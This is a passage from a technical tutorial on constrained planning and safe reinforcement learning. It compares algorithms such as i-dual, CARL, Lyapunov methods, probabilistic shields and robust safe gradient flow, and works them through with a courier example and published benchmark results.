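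2. Solve the linear program for the states found so far. Treat each frontier state as a temporary goal, and on arrival charge its heuristic costs to the objective and the budgets.
3. If the solution sends any flow into the frontier, return to step 1. Otherwise, stop and read off the policy.

As an example of this loop, suppose the courier can also transfer to a second depot across town, in one step and without risk. From there, the heuristic estimate is at least 5 more steps and no failures. With the 7% failure limit, the solution to the first linear program has the courier use the fast route 1.4 times on average and transfer in 30% of episodes, for a total of $1.4 + 0.3 \times 6 = 3.2$ steps. The second depot receives flow, so i-dual expands it.

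Now suppose the new states and their estimates show that every way onward takes at least 6 steps and fails with probability at least 2%. At the courier's price of 60 steps per failure, transferring comes to at least $1 + 6 + 60 \times 0.02 = 8.2$, compared with 8 for either of the original routes. The second program therefore sends nothing across town and returns the earlier optimum of 3.8 steps, so the software never has to generate the rest of the town.

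Admissible estimates never overestimate costs, so each small program's value, here first 3.2 and then 3.8, is a lower bound on the true optimum. Once no flow enters the frontier, the solution contains no estimates, so a real policy achieves the bound and is optimal.

An inadmissible heuristic can be faster, but using one for the objective may lead to a policy that costs more than necessary. Using one for a budget may make a feasible policy look infeasible, so i-dual could report that no solution exists when one does. Any policy that i-dual returns still meets the budgets, since the final program contains only real costs.

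In the rescue problems where half the squares were uncertain and the known survivor was four squares away, i-dual explored about 4,100 states on average, compared with 103,000 for the full program. In a problem with five blocks that can explode and destroy whatever is underneath, it explored about 3,500 states instead of 343,000 and took 10 seconds instead of 849.

The full program did better than i-dual with admissible heuristics when there was little to prune. With one elevator, four waiting passengers and two who had yet to call, the full program solved all 30 problems in an average of 138 seconds. I-dual with its most informative admissible heuristic solved none in 30 minutes. Computing that heuristic took 95% of the running time in a smaller elevator problem. With two elevators, two waiting passengers and two who had yet to call, the full program solved two of 30 problems and i-dual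 with admissible heuristics solved none. I-dual solved all 30 when it used an inadmissible heuristic for the objective and estimates of zero for the budgets. This combination doesn't guarantee an optimal policy, but it still finds a feasible one if one exists.

In these experiments, a dead end incurs 1,000 units of every cost, including the budgeted ones. A fuel budget of 50 units would then also limit the probability of a dead end to 5%, even if the modeller did not intend it. Trevizan and colleagues note that i-dual can also work without penalties, by prioritizing the probability of reaching the goal over cost, as described earlier.

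Estimating each cost separately also misses conflicts between costs. The courier can finish in 2 steps on average, and it can keep failures to 5%, but no policy does both. *Occupation Measure Heuristics for Probabilistic Planning* (Trevizan, Thiébaux and Haslum, 2017) addresses this with i2-dual, which computes the heuristic inside the linear program. For each variable in the planning description, i2-dual adds a small problem that tracks only that variable, and it requires each action to have the same expected number of uses in all of these problems. The estimates therefore account for both the probabilities and the conflict between costs. The courier problem has only one variable, the courier's location, so its estimate would be exact.

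### Searching for the right price

In 2025, Schmalz and Trevizan introduced CARL, an algorithm that leaves the budgets out of the search. For a single budget $b$ and a price $\lambda$, it computes

$$L(\lambda) = \min_\pi \left[\,C(\pi) + \lambda\,(D(\pi) - b)\,\right],$$

which is the lower bound from the previous section and takes only an ordinary shortest-path search to compute. CARL looks for the price that gives the highest bound, since that one equals the constrained optimum.

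The solution at one price shows in which direction to move. If $\pi$ is the best policy at price $\lambda$, then for any other price $\lambda'$,

$$L(\lambda') \le L(\lambda) + (\lambda' - \lambda)\,(D(\pi) - b),$$

because $\pi$ is still available at the new price. The excess $D(\pi) - b$ is called a *subgradient*, which plays the role of a slope even where $L$ has a kink. If the policy exceeds the budget, no lower price can give a better bound, so the price should rise. If the policy leaves part of the budget unused, no higher price can help.

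For the courier, two trial prices are enough to find the best one:

| Price | Best policy | Expected steps | Failure probability | Excess over 7% | $L$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | always-fast | 2 | 10% | +0.03 | 2 |
| 200 | always-slow | 5 | 5% | −0.02 | 1 |
| 60 | both, tied | 2 or 5 | 10% or 5% | +0.03 or −0.02 | 3.8 |

The first two rows give the lines $2 + 0.03\lambda$ and $5 - 0.02\lambda$, which cross at $\lambda = 60$. Solving the problem at that $\lambda$ finds no policy with a value below 3.8, so the search ends. In a larger model, a third policy might have a lower value at the crossing point. Its line would then replace one of the first two, and the search would continue from the new crossing.

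A simpler method adds a fixed multiple of the excess to the price. With a multiple of 1,600, the courier's price would go from 0 to 48, 96, 64, 32, 80 and back to 48, then repeat this five-price cycle forever. It never settles at 60, which is why such methods shrink their steps over time. The method selects always-fast at two of the five prices and always-slow at the other three. Because the excesses over a complete cycle must cancel, these proportions match the optimal mixture of 40% always-fast and 60% always-slow.

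CARL stores a separate expected total for each cost in every state and uses the price only to choose between actions. After solving the problem at one price, it can therefore read the excess directly from the totals stored at the starting state. It starts each search from the values found at the previous price, since a small change in price often leaves most of the policy unchanged.

With several budgets, CARL adjusts one price at a time, which can get stuck. Schmalz and Trevizan give an example with three actions that each lead straight to the goal. Listed as the objective followed by the two budgeted costs, the actions are (10, 1, 1), (1, 11, 0) and (1, 0, 11), and both budgets are 1. With both prices at zero, the bound is 1. Raising either price alone lowers the bound, because one of the last two actions uses none of that budget and is credited for the unused amount. Raising both prices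 to 1 brings the bound to 10, the true optimum. CARL can detect when it is stuck, because the policy it extracts costs more than the bound. It then switches to a slower method that changes all the prices together.

### Combining the tied policies

At the best price, an ordinary search algorithm would return one policy. For the courier, this would be either always-fast, which breaks the 7% limit, or always-slow, which takes 5 steps when 3.8 are enough. The price alone does not give the right mixture (see the previous section).

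CARL therefore keeps every action that is tied for best and solves a small system of equations for the expected visits to those actions alone. For the courier, the system is

$$0.5\,n_f + 0.2\,n_s = 1, \qquad n_f + n_s = 3.8, \qquad 0.05\,n_f + 0.01\,n_s = 0.07.$$

As before, the first equation is the balance equation and the third requires the whole budget to be used. The second sets the cost equal to the best bound. The solution is again 0.8 fast attempts and 3 slow ones. This system covers only states that some optimal policy for the priced problem can reach, so it is usually much smaller than the full linear program.

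Ties can matter even when every price is zero. Schmalz and Trevizan describe a commuter who can run to work or take a taxi, which take the same time. Running exceeds the limit on effort and the taxi exceeds the limit on money, but choosing between them with a fair coin meets both limits. The limits don't increase the travel time, so their prices are zero, but the commuter still can't always run or always take the taxi.

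A search for one optimal policy can stop while its estimates for other states are still too optimistic. Those estimates can make a poor action look tied for best and hide another optimal action. To find all the ties, CARL continues until the values are accurate, to within a small tolerance, for every policy that is best under its current estimates.

### How CARL performed

Schmalz and Trevizan compared CARL with i-dual and i2-dual on 43 problems from five domains: search and rescue, elevators, exploding blocks, a printer with unreliable parts, and a car that may get flat tyres. Each problem had 30 instances, some of which differed only in the random seed. Each run had one processor core, 4 gigabytes of memory and 30 minutes.

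CARL solved 1,264 of the 1,290 instances, while the earlier methods solved 808. On problems where every algorithm solved all instances, CARL was on average 10 times faster than the strongest competitor. It had to solve an average of 6.7 priced problems per instance, and never more than 30. On one problem with eight exploding blocks, it solved all 30 instances and the other methods solved none.

All 26 failures came from the elevator domain, which limits each passenger's waiting and travel times separately. With one elevator, two waiting passengers and two yet to call, there are eight budgets. CARL solved 22 of these 30 instances, and i-dual solved all of them. In some one-elevator instances, adjusting the Lagrange multipliers one at a time got stuck, and the slower method did not finish in time. This did not happen with two elevators, where CARL did better than its competitors, although some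 of the problems with fixed multipliers were still too hard to solve in time.

CARL was also slower on printer problems with tight limits on failures. With a failure limit of 0.2 and a second limit on the use of one component, it took about 600 seconds, compared with 65 for i2-dual. Its heuristics don't account for the limits, so it explores regions that i2-dual can rule out. With a failure limit of 0.6, CARL solved every instance in about five minutes, while i2-dual solved none.

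The benchmarks came from earlier papers, so Schmalz and Trevizan did not choose them to suit their method. But solved instances had on average only 0.62 prices above zero, and in the tyre problems nearly all prices were zero. The results are therefore strong evidence for the method on models in which few budgets raise the cost of the best policy, and weaker evidence on models with many conflicting limits.

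### When the policy may not randomise

Some applications rule out randomised policies. *Finding Optimal Deterministic Policies for Constrained Stochastic Shortest Path Problems* (Schmalz and Trevizan, 2024) mentions aviation rules that may not permit them, ethical objections to them in medicine, and teams of robots that cannot coordinate if each robot randomises independently.

They illustrate the cost of a deterministic rule with a single trip at one of three speeds:

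| Speed | Money | Fuel | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| slow | 1 | 1 | 7 |
| medium | 7 | 5 | 4 |
| fast | 5 | 9 | 2 |

Fuel and time may each be at most 5. The cheapest randomised policy goes slowly with probability 0.6 and fast otherwise, and its average cost is 2.6. The best deterministic policy always chooses medium speed and has a cost of 7, which is 2.7 times as high, but it meets both limits on every trip. The randomised policy meets them only on average and breaks one on every trip, because a slow trip takes too long and a fast one uses too much fuel.

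Finding the best deterministic policy is NP-hard, so any exact method may be slow in the worst case. Hong and Williams describe a two-stage method in *An anytime algorithm for constrained stochastic shortest path problems with deterministic policies* (2023). The first stage searches for the best prices, much as CARL does, and keeps the lowest-cost policy found that meets the budgets. The second stage lists deterministic policies in increasing order of priced cost. The priced cost of the latest policy listed is a lower bound on the cost of every feasible policy not yet listed, so the search stops when this bound reaches the cost of the best feasible policy found so far. If the search is stopped early, that policy is still usable, and the difference between its cost and the bound is the most that the optimum could improve on it.

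The knapsack example from the previous section, with three customers and a charge budget of 10, shows how many policies the method may have to examine. The best price is 1.4 units of value per unit of charge. The bounds are upper limits because the aim is to maximise value. The eight possible sets of customers have bounds of 14.6, 14, 13.6 and 13, with two sets at each level. The best feasible set is in the last pair, so the method must work through nearly every policy before it can prove which is best.

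Schmalz and Trevizan's alternative, i2-dual-det, grows the model as i2-dual does but allows only one action per state. The integer program in the previous section imposes this through the constant $N$. If $N$ is too small, the program can exclude the optimum, and if it is far too large, rounding errors can let a second action through. The longest expected episode, which sets $N$ in a transient model, is infinite if some policy never finishes. In that case, the cost of any known feasible policy, divided by the cost of the cheapest step, will do. For the courier, always-slow takes 5 steps, so no better policy uses any action more than 5 times on average. The solver can also enforce one action per state directly, without such a constant. Schmalz and Trevizan found this version faster in most of their tests, some of which appear here:

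| Problem | Hong and Williams | i2-dual-det |
|---|---|---|
| Search and rescue, 5 by 5 grid | 30 solved, 229 s | none solved |
| Five exploding blocks, limit 0.20 | 30 solved, 0.2 s | 30 solved, 1.6 s |
| Five exploding blocks, limit 0.17 | 30 solved, 839 s | 30 solved, 17 s |
| Printer, no failures allowed, one component restricted | none solved | 30 solved, 17 s |
| Flat tyres, four budgets | none solved | 30 solved, 206 s |

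The two exploding-blocks rows differ only in the limit. Tightening it from 0.20 to 0.17 made Hong and Williams's method about 4,000 times slower, because it had to list many more policies. Their method is also slow to prove that no solution exists. On a three-block problem with limits that no policy could meet, it listed 3,000 policies in 30 minutes without reaching an answer, while i2-dual-det needed less than a second.

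### Dividing the task or accepting a small loss

Many tasks have natural parts, such as the rooms of a building. Hong and Williams (2022), in *Hierarchical Constrained Stochastic Shortest Path Planning via Cost Budget Allocation*, plan a robot's escape from a burning building with six rooms. They choose the doors and hallways in one problem and the path through each room in smaller ones. All the problems share a limit on fire damage, so damage in one room reduces the amount allowed in the others. Damage in a room counts toward the limit in proportion to the probability that the robot crosses that room. For example, if the robot needs a detour only when a door is locked, which happens 10% of the time, a tenth of the detour's damage counts.

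The method divides the possible budget allocations into boxes, each with a range of allocations for every room. To get an optimistic bound for a box, it assumes each room can use the top of its range but counts only the bottom against the shared budget. Actual plans for the rooms give a pessimistic bound. The method then splits the box with the lowest optimistic bound and repeats.

The bounds are certain to meet if the method solves every room's problem exactly, but in the experiments Hong and Williams used only the first stage of their two-stage algorithm for each room. They tested seven damage limits on a model with 18,644 states. For every limit, the method found a feasible policy at most 1.74% worse than the optimum within a fifth of the time an integer program needed for the whole building. These results come from one building, and the method is useful only when the parts have few connections.

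For tasks with a fixed number of steps, Khonji's approximation scheme from the previous section is another option, under the conditions given there. Its simplest version assumes that no two states share a future and takes time proportional to

$$\left(\frac{h^2 \ln h + 1}{\varepsilon}\right)^{\gamma+1}$$

for each state-action pair, where $h$ is the number of steps, $\varepsilon$ the accepted loss and $\gamma$ the largest number of possible next states. For ten steps, a 10% loss and three next states, this is about $3 \times 10^{13}$. A refined version solves a knapsack problem at each step, so the number of next states no longer appears in the exponent. Even so, a polynomial bound does not by itself make a method practical.

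*Deterministic Policies for Constrained Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* offers a similar guarantee when a policy's cost can be computed recursively over both time and states. This covers limits on expected total cost as well as limits that must hold in every episode or at every step.

### Choosing a method

If the software can list the reachable states, it is best to start with the full linear program, which requires no heuristic. In the 2016 experiments, this approach solved elevator problems with about 118,000 states in six minutes. Solving the problem once without the budgets is also worthwhile. If the resulting policy meets the budgets anyway, it is optimal and deterministic.

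For larger models, CARL is a good first choice when there are one or two budgets, or when most of the limits are loose. When many limits conflict, or a tight one rules out most of the model, i2-dual is likely to do better. A few trial prices will often show which case applies. At a price of 50, for example, the courier's lower bound is 3.5 steps, and the feasible policy always-slow takes 5. If further prices barely narrow such a gap, or never produce a feasible policy, a method that includes the budgets in its search is more promising.

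For deterministic policies, Hong and Williams's method suits problems where the limits are loose or a good policy is needed quickly, while i2-dual-det suits problems where the limits are tight and conflicting, or may be impossible to meet. Before accepting the extra cost of a deterministic policy, the operator should check whether the rule against randomising also forbids counting attempts. If counting is allowed, it may recover most of the loss, as it did for the courier.

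## Learning a policy from episodes

The methods so far all need the transition probabilities. An operator with a new robot may not know them, but can run episodes and record their costs. For the courier, the operator would only need to estimate six probabilities and put them into the linear program. But a walking robot's state is a long list of joint angles and speeds, so engineers usually adjust its policy directly, a little after each batch of episodes.

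The final policy has to stay within the budget, and if the training episodes run on real hardware, so should the policies tried before it.

### Following the gradient without a discount

A *policy gradient* method describes the policy by a list of parameters $\theta$, estimates how the expected total changes with each parameter, and moves the parameters a small step in the direction that improves it. Most proofs that such methods converge assume a discount factor below 1. Developers now often train language models by reinforcement learning with no discount and no fixed limit on the length of the text, which motivated Lee and Ryu to ask how much of the theory still holds in that setting.

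They give a small example in which the value jumps at the optimal policy, so it has no gradient there. In one state, the process can stay for a reward of 0 or move on for a reward of −1. Staying forever is worth 0, but a policy that moves on with any positive probability will eventually do so, and is worth −1. The failure probability of a courier that can wait jumps in the same way, from 0 if it always waits to at least 5% under any other policy.

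The courier's tie between waiting and taking the slow route also arises in a state where the process can either stay or collect a reward of 1 by moving on. Both actions have an optimal value of 1, so methods that learn the optimal values first and then derive a policy from them may produce one that stays forever. Policy gradient methods avoid this problem because they evaluate the policy in use.

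To avoid the jump, Lee and Ryu consider only policies that give every action a positive probability. Neural-network policies usually do this because their last layer is a softmax, which turns scores into positive probabilities. In a finite model, a state is transient if the process can move from it to a state from which it cannot return. This depends only on which transitions are possible, and those are the same for all policies that use every action. These policies therefore have the same transient states, and their values change continuously with the action probabilities.

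The usual gradient formula weights each state by its discounted visits, which have no useful counterpart if a state can recur forever. Lee and Ryu replace them with the *transient visitation measure*, which counts expected visits to transient states only. In a transient model, this is simply the expected number of visits $n_\pi(x)$. Let $q_\pi(x,a)$ be the expected total cost of taking action $a$ in state $x$ and following $\pi$ afterwards. The gradient is then

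$$\nabla_\theta\, C(\pi_\theta) = \sum_x n_{\pi_\theta}(x) \sum_a q_{\pi_\theta}(x,a)\,\nabla_\theta\, \pi_\theta(a \mid x).$$

The formula can be checked on the courier example. Let $p$ be the probability of picking "fast" at each step. The expected number of steps is then $1/(0.2+0.3p)$. At $p = 0.5$ this is 2.86, which is also the expected number of visits to the depot. Starting with a fast attempt takes $1 + 0.5 \times 2.86 = 2.43$ steps in total on average, and starting with a slow one takes $1 + 0.8 \times 2.86 = 3.29$. The formula gives $2.86 \times (2.43 - 3.29) \approx -2.45$, which matches the derivative of $1/(0.2+0.3p)$ at $p = 0.5$.

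The learner can estimate the policy gradient without knowing the transition probabilities. It runs each episode to the end and, for every action taken, multiplies the gradient of $\log \pi_\theta(a \mid x)$ by the cost that followed. Summing these products over the episode counts each state once for every time the robot visited it. With a discounted objective, a visit at step $t$ should also be weighted by $\gamma^t$, but an undiscounted objective doesn't need this weight. Mestres and colleagues list the common practice of omitting $\gamma^t$ as one source of bias in their own training.

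### How fast the gradient methods converge

Lee and Ryu prove convergence for two methods, both of which store a separate probability for every state and action. *Projected policy gradient* takes an ordinary gradient step and then moves the result to the nearest policy in which every probability is at least some small $\alpha$. After $k$ updates, the gap to the best such policy is at most a constant divided by $k$. The constant grows with the numbers of states and actions, and with the longest expected time these policies spend in transient states.

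*Natural policy gradient* multiplies each action's probability by $\exp(-\eta\, q_\pi(x,a))$, where $\eta$ is the step size, and rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. With $\eta = 1$, one update would raise the courier's probability of "fast" from 0.5 to about 0.70. With a fixed step size, the gap again shrinks like $1/k$, but the rate no longer depends directly on the size of the model. If the step size grows at a suitable rate, the gap shrinks by a constant factor per update. To choose that rate, the learner needs to know how far the optimal policy's visits differ from the starting distribution, and it usually doesn't.

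These results are for exact values. Lee and Ryu also bound the number of samples needed for an error of $\varepsilon$ when a simulator can restart from any state and action. The bound grows like $1/\varepsilon^5$ for the fixed step size and $1/\varepsilon^2$ for the growing one, so halving the error multiplies the bound by 32 and 4, respectively.

The limit is the best value that policies using every action can approach. In the example with the jump, that is −1 although the optimum is 0, and in the experiments the error never disappeared. If no reward is negative, the limit is the true optimum. This result doesn't cover a courier penalized for time, whose rewards are all negative. In a transient model, however, the limit is also the true optimum, because the matrix $I - Q$ has an inverse under every policy, including those that never use some actions, so the value cannot jump.

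Experiments on a 4-by-4 grid and a 3-by-7 grid matched the predictions. Lee and Ryu leave the ordinary softmax gradient to future work, along with policies, such as neural networks, that cannot represent every possible rule. The proofs therefore do not cover the language models that motivated them.

### Adding a price for failures

The multiplier from the linear program gives a simple way to bring in a budget. The learner follows the gradient of the priced cost $C + \lambda D$ and, after each batch, changes the price by a small multiple $\kappa$ of the measured excess:

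$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\{0,\; \lambda + \kappa\,(\hat D - b)\}.$$

Here $\hat D$ is the share of recent episodes that ended in failure. If the robot fails too often, failing becomes more expensive.

For the courier, the gradient of the expected time with respect to $p$ is $-0.3n^2$, where $n$ is the expected number of steps, and the gradient of the failure probability is $0.005n^2$. The priced cost therefore has the gradient

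$$(0.005\lambda - 0.3)\,n^2.$$

When the Lagrange multiplier is below 60, the learner moves towards always-fast, and when it is above 60, towards always-slow. At exactly 60 the gradient is zero for every $p$, so it doesn't move the policy towards the optimal value of 0.21. In practice the multiplier overshoots. While it is below 60, $p$ rises until the robot fails in more than 7% of episodes. The multiplier then climbs past 60, $p$ falls, failures drop below 7%, and the multiplier comes down again. If both quantities change in very small steps, they circle the solution without getting closer. With larger simultaneous steps, they spiral outwards.

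As in the price search of the previous section, the average over a full circle is still right, with 7% failures and 3.8 steps. Storing all the policies from one circle and drawing one at random for each episode would give an optimal mixture, but the latest policy alone might fail in 9% of episodes.

Lee and Ryu's theorems assume a single fixed reward, so they apply only while the price is fixed. Even then, they show only that the priced cost approaches its minimum, and at the right price every courier policy attains that minimum, including always-fast. The theorems do not show that the price and policy converge together, or that any policy produced during learning meets the budget.

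A policy that uses every action may also be unable to meet the constraint. If the courier can wait at zero cost, every policy that uses all the actions fails at least 5% of the time. With a failure limit of 3%, the Lagrange multiplier therefore grows without bound. The "quit" state described earlier fixes this too.

Ordinary software settings can also slow learning. Mestres and colleagues used PPO-Lagrangian as a baseline. It combines this update of the Lagrange multiplier with PPO, a widely used policy gradient algorithm that limits how far each update can move the policy. The multiplier starts at 1, and its parameter changes by roughly 0.05 per update when the excess keeps the same sign. At that rate, the multiplier would take about 1,200 updates to reach 60, and the courier would mostly take the fast route until then. Counting failures in percentage points would lower the required multiplier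 to 0.6.

The same baseline limits the average cost per step. When all episodes have the same length, this is equivalent to limiting the total cost, with the limit rescaled. For the courier the two constraints differ, and the robot could satisfy the limit on the average by waiting between attempts, since each wait adds a step with no risk.

### Three ways to stay within the budget while learning

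Chow and colleagues objected in their 2018 paper that multiplier methods are safe only in the limit. They and others have developed methods that control the policies used during training as well. These differ mainly in what the engineer must know beforehand:

| Method | What it needs | What it guarantees during training |
|---|---|---|
| Lyapunov functions | a policy that meets the budget, and accurate values for it | every new policy meets the budget |
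| Probabilistic shield | the transition probabilities that affect safety | every policy meets the failure limit |
| Robust safe gradient flow | sampled episodes | any excess stays below a margin that depends on estimation errors |

### Lyapunov functions

The method of Chow and colleagues starts from a baseline policy that already meets the budget. It then builds a function $L$ that gives each state an allowance for future constrained cost, with $L = 0$ in absorbing states and $L(x_0) \le b$ at the start. A new policy is acceptable if, in every state $x$,

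$$\sum_a \pi(a \mid x)\left[d(x,a) + \sum_y P(y \mid x,a)\,L(y)\right] \le L(x).$$

The cost of the next step plus the expected allowance afterwards must not exceed the current allowance. Applying this inequality repeatedly shows that the policy's expected total cost from the start is at most $L(x_0)$. The same argument was used with the weight functions to bound the length of an episode. The limit on the whole episode becomes a separate condition in each state, which a learner can enforce while improving the policy there.

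The simplest way to choose $L$ is to divide the baseline's unused budget by its expected number of steps and add the result to the constrained cost of every step. $L$ is then the baseline's expected total of these increased costs. The learner improves the policy as far as the inequality allows, then repeats the process with the new policy as the baseline.

With always-slow as the baseline, the courier has 0.02 of its budget left and takes 5 steps, so the surcharge is 0.004 per step and $L$ at the depot is $5 \times 0.014 = 0.07$. The inequality for a policy that picks "fast" with probability $p$ is

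$$0.01 + 0.04p + (0.8 - 0.3p) \times 0.07 \le 0.07,$$

which gives $p \le 4/19 \approx 0.21$. The fastest policy that satisfies it is the constrained optimum, found in a single update.

This works so well because the courier makes all its decisions in one state. With several states, the surcharge also determines how the budget is divided among them, and the division may be poor. Suppose a robot makes two crossings, each with a shortcut that has a 1% chance of wrecking it. The shortcut saves ten minutes at the first crossing and two at the second, and the failure limit is 1%. The baseline takes no shortcuts, so each crossing gets half the budget, and the robot learns to take each shortcut about half the time. This saves about six minutes, whereas always taking only the first shortcut would save ten. The next update cannot correct the division, because the budget is now fully used and the surcharge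 is therefore zero. With a surcharge of zero, the robot cannot take more risk at one crossing even if it takes less at the other.

Chow and colleagues prove that no update takes the policy over budget or increases its cost. They prove optimality only if the baseline is close enough to the optimal policy, a condition they acknowledge is hard to check. When neural networks estimate the values, the safety guarantee also depends on the accuracy of those estimates.

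They tested the method on the 25-by-25 grid described earlier, in which 5% of moves go in a random direction and episodes last at most 200 steps. In the planning tests, they gave the algorithm the model and varied the share of squares with obstacles from zero to a half. The version based on policy iteration met the budget at every density and performed well. The multiplier method came close to the optimum in most settings but began to exceed the budget as obstacles became denser.

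The learning tests began with a random policy, so the assumption of a safe baseline did not hold. Once the Lyapunov methods found a safe policy, the policies they learned later were also safe. The multiplier methods often earned less and broke the limits more, even though the researchers had tuned the multiplier by an extensive search. All of this evidence comes from one kind of grid.

### Shields that track the remaining risk

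A *shield* is software that restricts which actions the learner may take. The shield by Hamel-De le Court and colleagues requires information about how actions affect safety, but not about the rewards. It first computes, for each state, the lowest failure probability that any policy can achieve from there, or a slight overestimate. Ordinary value iteration approaches this probability from below, which would make states look safer than they are, so the shield uses a variant with guaranteed upper bounds.

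The state then gets one more component, the failure probability $u$ that the robot is still allowed. At each step, the learner picks an action, possibly at random, and also assigns an allowance to every state that might come next. Two rules apply:

- The expected next allowance must not exceed the current one, with failure counting as an allowance of 1.
- No state may get less than its lowest achievable failure probability.

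The expected allowance therefore never rises, and since failure counts as 1, the probability of failure is at most the initial allowance. This holds for every policy the shield permits, so the learner can use any standard algorithm and explore freely among those policies.

The argument resembles the one for Lyapunov functions, but here the learner chooses how to divide the risk. At the two crossings, it can always take the first shortcut and give the second crossing a risk allowance of zero.

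For the courier, the allowance starts at 0.07 and can never fall below 0.05 at the depot. If the robot takes the slow route and is still at the depot afterwards, its new allowance $u'$ must satisfy $0.01 + 0.8u' \le 0.07$, so it can be at most 0.075. Further slow attempts raise this maximum to 0.081, 0.089 and 0.099. Taking the fast route forever requires an allowance of 0.10. After four slow attempts the allowance is just short of this, and under the rules the robot can take the fast route with probability 0.883. This reproduces the policy from the linear programming section that makes four slow attempts and a fifth with probability 0.117.

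That policy was only one of several with the same totals, so keeping track of past attempts gained nothing in expectation. This changes if the reward has a discount and the failure limit does not. Let the courier earn 1 for a delivery, discounted at 0.9 per step, with failures still limited to 7%. Four policies that use the whole limit now differ:

| Policy | Discounted reward |
|---|---|
| slow four or five times, then fast | 0.715 |
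| fast with probability 0.21 at every step | 0.727 |
| one route, drawn at the start | 0.734 |
| fast with probability 0.8 at the first step, then slow | 0.740 |

The last policy is the best of all. A fast attempt raises the failure probability by the same amount whenever the robot makes it, but discounting makes the time saved worth less later in the episode, so the robot should make its fast attempt first. No stationary policy can restrict the fast attempt to the start, because the depot is the same state at every step. The shield can, because its allowance drops from 0.07 to 0.05 after the first attempt, and 0.05 permits only the slow route.

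Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that the best policy in the shielded model solves the original problem if the lowest failure probabilities are exact. If some policy fails less often than the limit allows, the loss from overestimating these probabilities disappears as the estimates improve.

They tested the shield with PPO on six tasks, with failure limits between 0.1% and 5%. The smallest task had 81 states. The largest, a version of Pacman, had over 100,000 states in the part of the model that matters for safety, which leaves out the coins. The shielded learner met the limit throughout training in every task. On four grid tasks where the highest possible reward was 1, it earned 1 or close to it. PPO-Lagrangian and another standard method, constrained policy optimisation (CPO), learned to meet the limits, but neither earned a good reward in every task.

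The guarantee depends on how accurate the safety model is, because the shield cannot detect errors in the model's transition probabilities. The learner also has more choices to make, because it must set an allowance for every possible next state.

### Shields with a backup policy

*RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) avoids the extra choices by training two policies, a task policy for reward and a backup policy only for safety. The shield gives each step $t$ a share $\varepsilon_t$ of the failure limit. It allows the task policy's action if taking it and then following the backup policy fails with probability below $\varepsilon_t$. Otherwise, the backup policy acts.

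Their safety theorem requires the shares to sum to no more than the limit, and the backup policy to meet the limit from the start. As stated, these conditions are too weak. Suppose the limit is 5% over two steps, with a share of 2.5% each. At the first step, every action wrecks the robot with probability 4%. At the second, the backup is perfectly safe and the task policy wants an action with a 2.4% risk. Following the backup alone fails in 4% of episodes, so both conditions hold. The shield hands the first step to the backup, which still takes the 4% risk, and then lets the risky action through. The robot fails with probability

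$$0.04 + 0.96 \times 0.024 \approx 6.3\%.$$

Each permitted action can add its share of risk to the backup's risk. The guarantee holds if the backup's risk plus the sum of all the shares stays within the limit.

The rule can also be too strict, because it counts the backup's entire future risk against one step's share of the limit. A fast attempt followed by slow ones fails with probability 7.5%, so a courier with a 7% limit may never take the fast route. Goodall and Belardinelli acknowledge that dividing the limit evenly is usually too cautious, and propose a running budget that subtracts only each step's immediate risk.

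Their comparison with ProbShield, apparently the 2025 shield, gives both methods the true transition probabilities:

| Task | Required safety | RECREG: reward, safety | ProbShield: reward, safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Media streaming | 96% | −21.4, 95.1% | −26.0, 99.0% |
| Bridge crossing | 95% | 1.00, 100% | 0.93, 97.8% |
| Coloured bombs | 99% | 26.3, 99.7% | 19.0, 98.5% |
| Small Pacman | 99% | 0.995, 99.7% | 0.966, 99.3% |

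RECREG earned more reward than ProbShield in all four tasks. Each method fell slightly short of the required safety in one task, by about the size of the reported uncertainty. ProbShield's lower rewards are consistent with its optimality theorem, which concerns the best policy in the shielded model and does not address how easily a learner finds it.

RECREG can also learn the transition probabilities. For the guarantee to hold, the robot must then try each action in each state a number of times proportional to $(H/\varepsilon')^2$ and to the number of states, where $H$ is the number of steps within which danger becomes apparent and $\varepsilon'$ is smaller than the share of one step. For $H = 10$ and $\varepsilon' = 0.001$, the first factor is 100 million. The guarantee begins only after the robot has gathered this experience, so it does not cover the early part of training.

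### Robust safe gradient flow

Mestres and colleagues assume no model and no safe baseline. Their method changes the gradient step itself. For parameters $\theta$, it chooses the direction $\xi$ that solves

$$\text{minimise } \tfrac12\,\|\xi + \nabla C(\theta)\|^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad \alpha\,(D(\theta) - b) + \nabla D(\theta)^{\top}\xi + \tfrac{\beta}{2}\|\xi\|^2 \le 0,$$

and moves to $\theta + h\xi$. The direction stays as close as possible to the ordinary downhill step $-\nabla C$. The constraint lets the step use up only part of the remaining budget, controlled by $\alpha$, and the term with $\beta$ allows for the curvature of $D$. If the method knows the gradients exactly and $h$ is small enough, a policy that meets the budget stays within it after every update.

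The courier example shows this effect again, with $p$ as the only parameter. At always-slow, the downhill direction for time is 7.5, although $p$ must lie between 0 and 1. With $\alpha = \beta = 1$, the constraint reduces it to 0.11. If $h = 0.9$, the failure probability after successive updates is 6.1%, 6.6% and 6.9%, approaching 7% from below, whereas a multiplier method would repeatedly exceed 7%.

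In practice, the method estimates $D$ and both gradients from a batch of episodes. The estimates contain random error, and many also have bias, for example because a neural network predicts the future cost. For an initial policy that meets the budget, Mestres and colleagues prove that after every one of $K$ updates the excess over the budget is at most

$$\zeta + \sigma + \frac{(\sqrt{m}\,\tilde\zeta + \sigma)^2}{2\alpha\,(\beta - \Lambda h)},$$

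with probability at least $1 - K\bar\delta$. Here $\zeta$ bounds the bias in the estimate of $D$, $\tilde\zeta$ the bias in each component of its gradient, and $\sigma$ the random error. The policy has $m$ parameters, $\Lambda$ limits how quickly the gradient of $D$ changes, and $\bar\delta$ is the chance of an unusually bad batch. More episodes reduce $\sigma$ but not the bias. An operator who knew the margin could subtract it from the budget and so meet the original limit. If the initial policy is unsafe, its excess shrinks by a factor of $1 - \alpha h$ per update until it reaches the same margin.

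They also prove that some of the policies visited come close to satisfying the first-order conditions for a constrained optimum, again up to bias and random error. For a neural network, such a policy may not be the best one.

The tests used a Unitree G1 humanoid and a small Crazyflie drone. The humanoid learned to walk, to squat without lowering its base below 0.4 metres, and to crawl with its base and head no higher than 0.2 metres. The drone flew to targets that moved every five seconds, among obstacles that sometimes came straight at it. All training took place in simulation, and the policies then ran on the real robots.

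Over five runs per method, the humanoid broke its safety conditions in far fewer episodes with this method than with plain PPO, for similar rewards. In the squatting task, the method was also safer than CPO and PPO-Lagrangian. It earned more reward than CPO and about as much as PPO-Lagrangian. Plain PPO with a penalty for unsafe states did equally well if the penalty was the right size, but that size varied widely between tasks.

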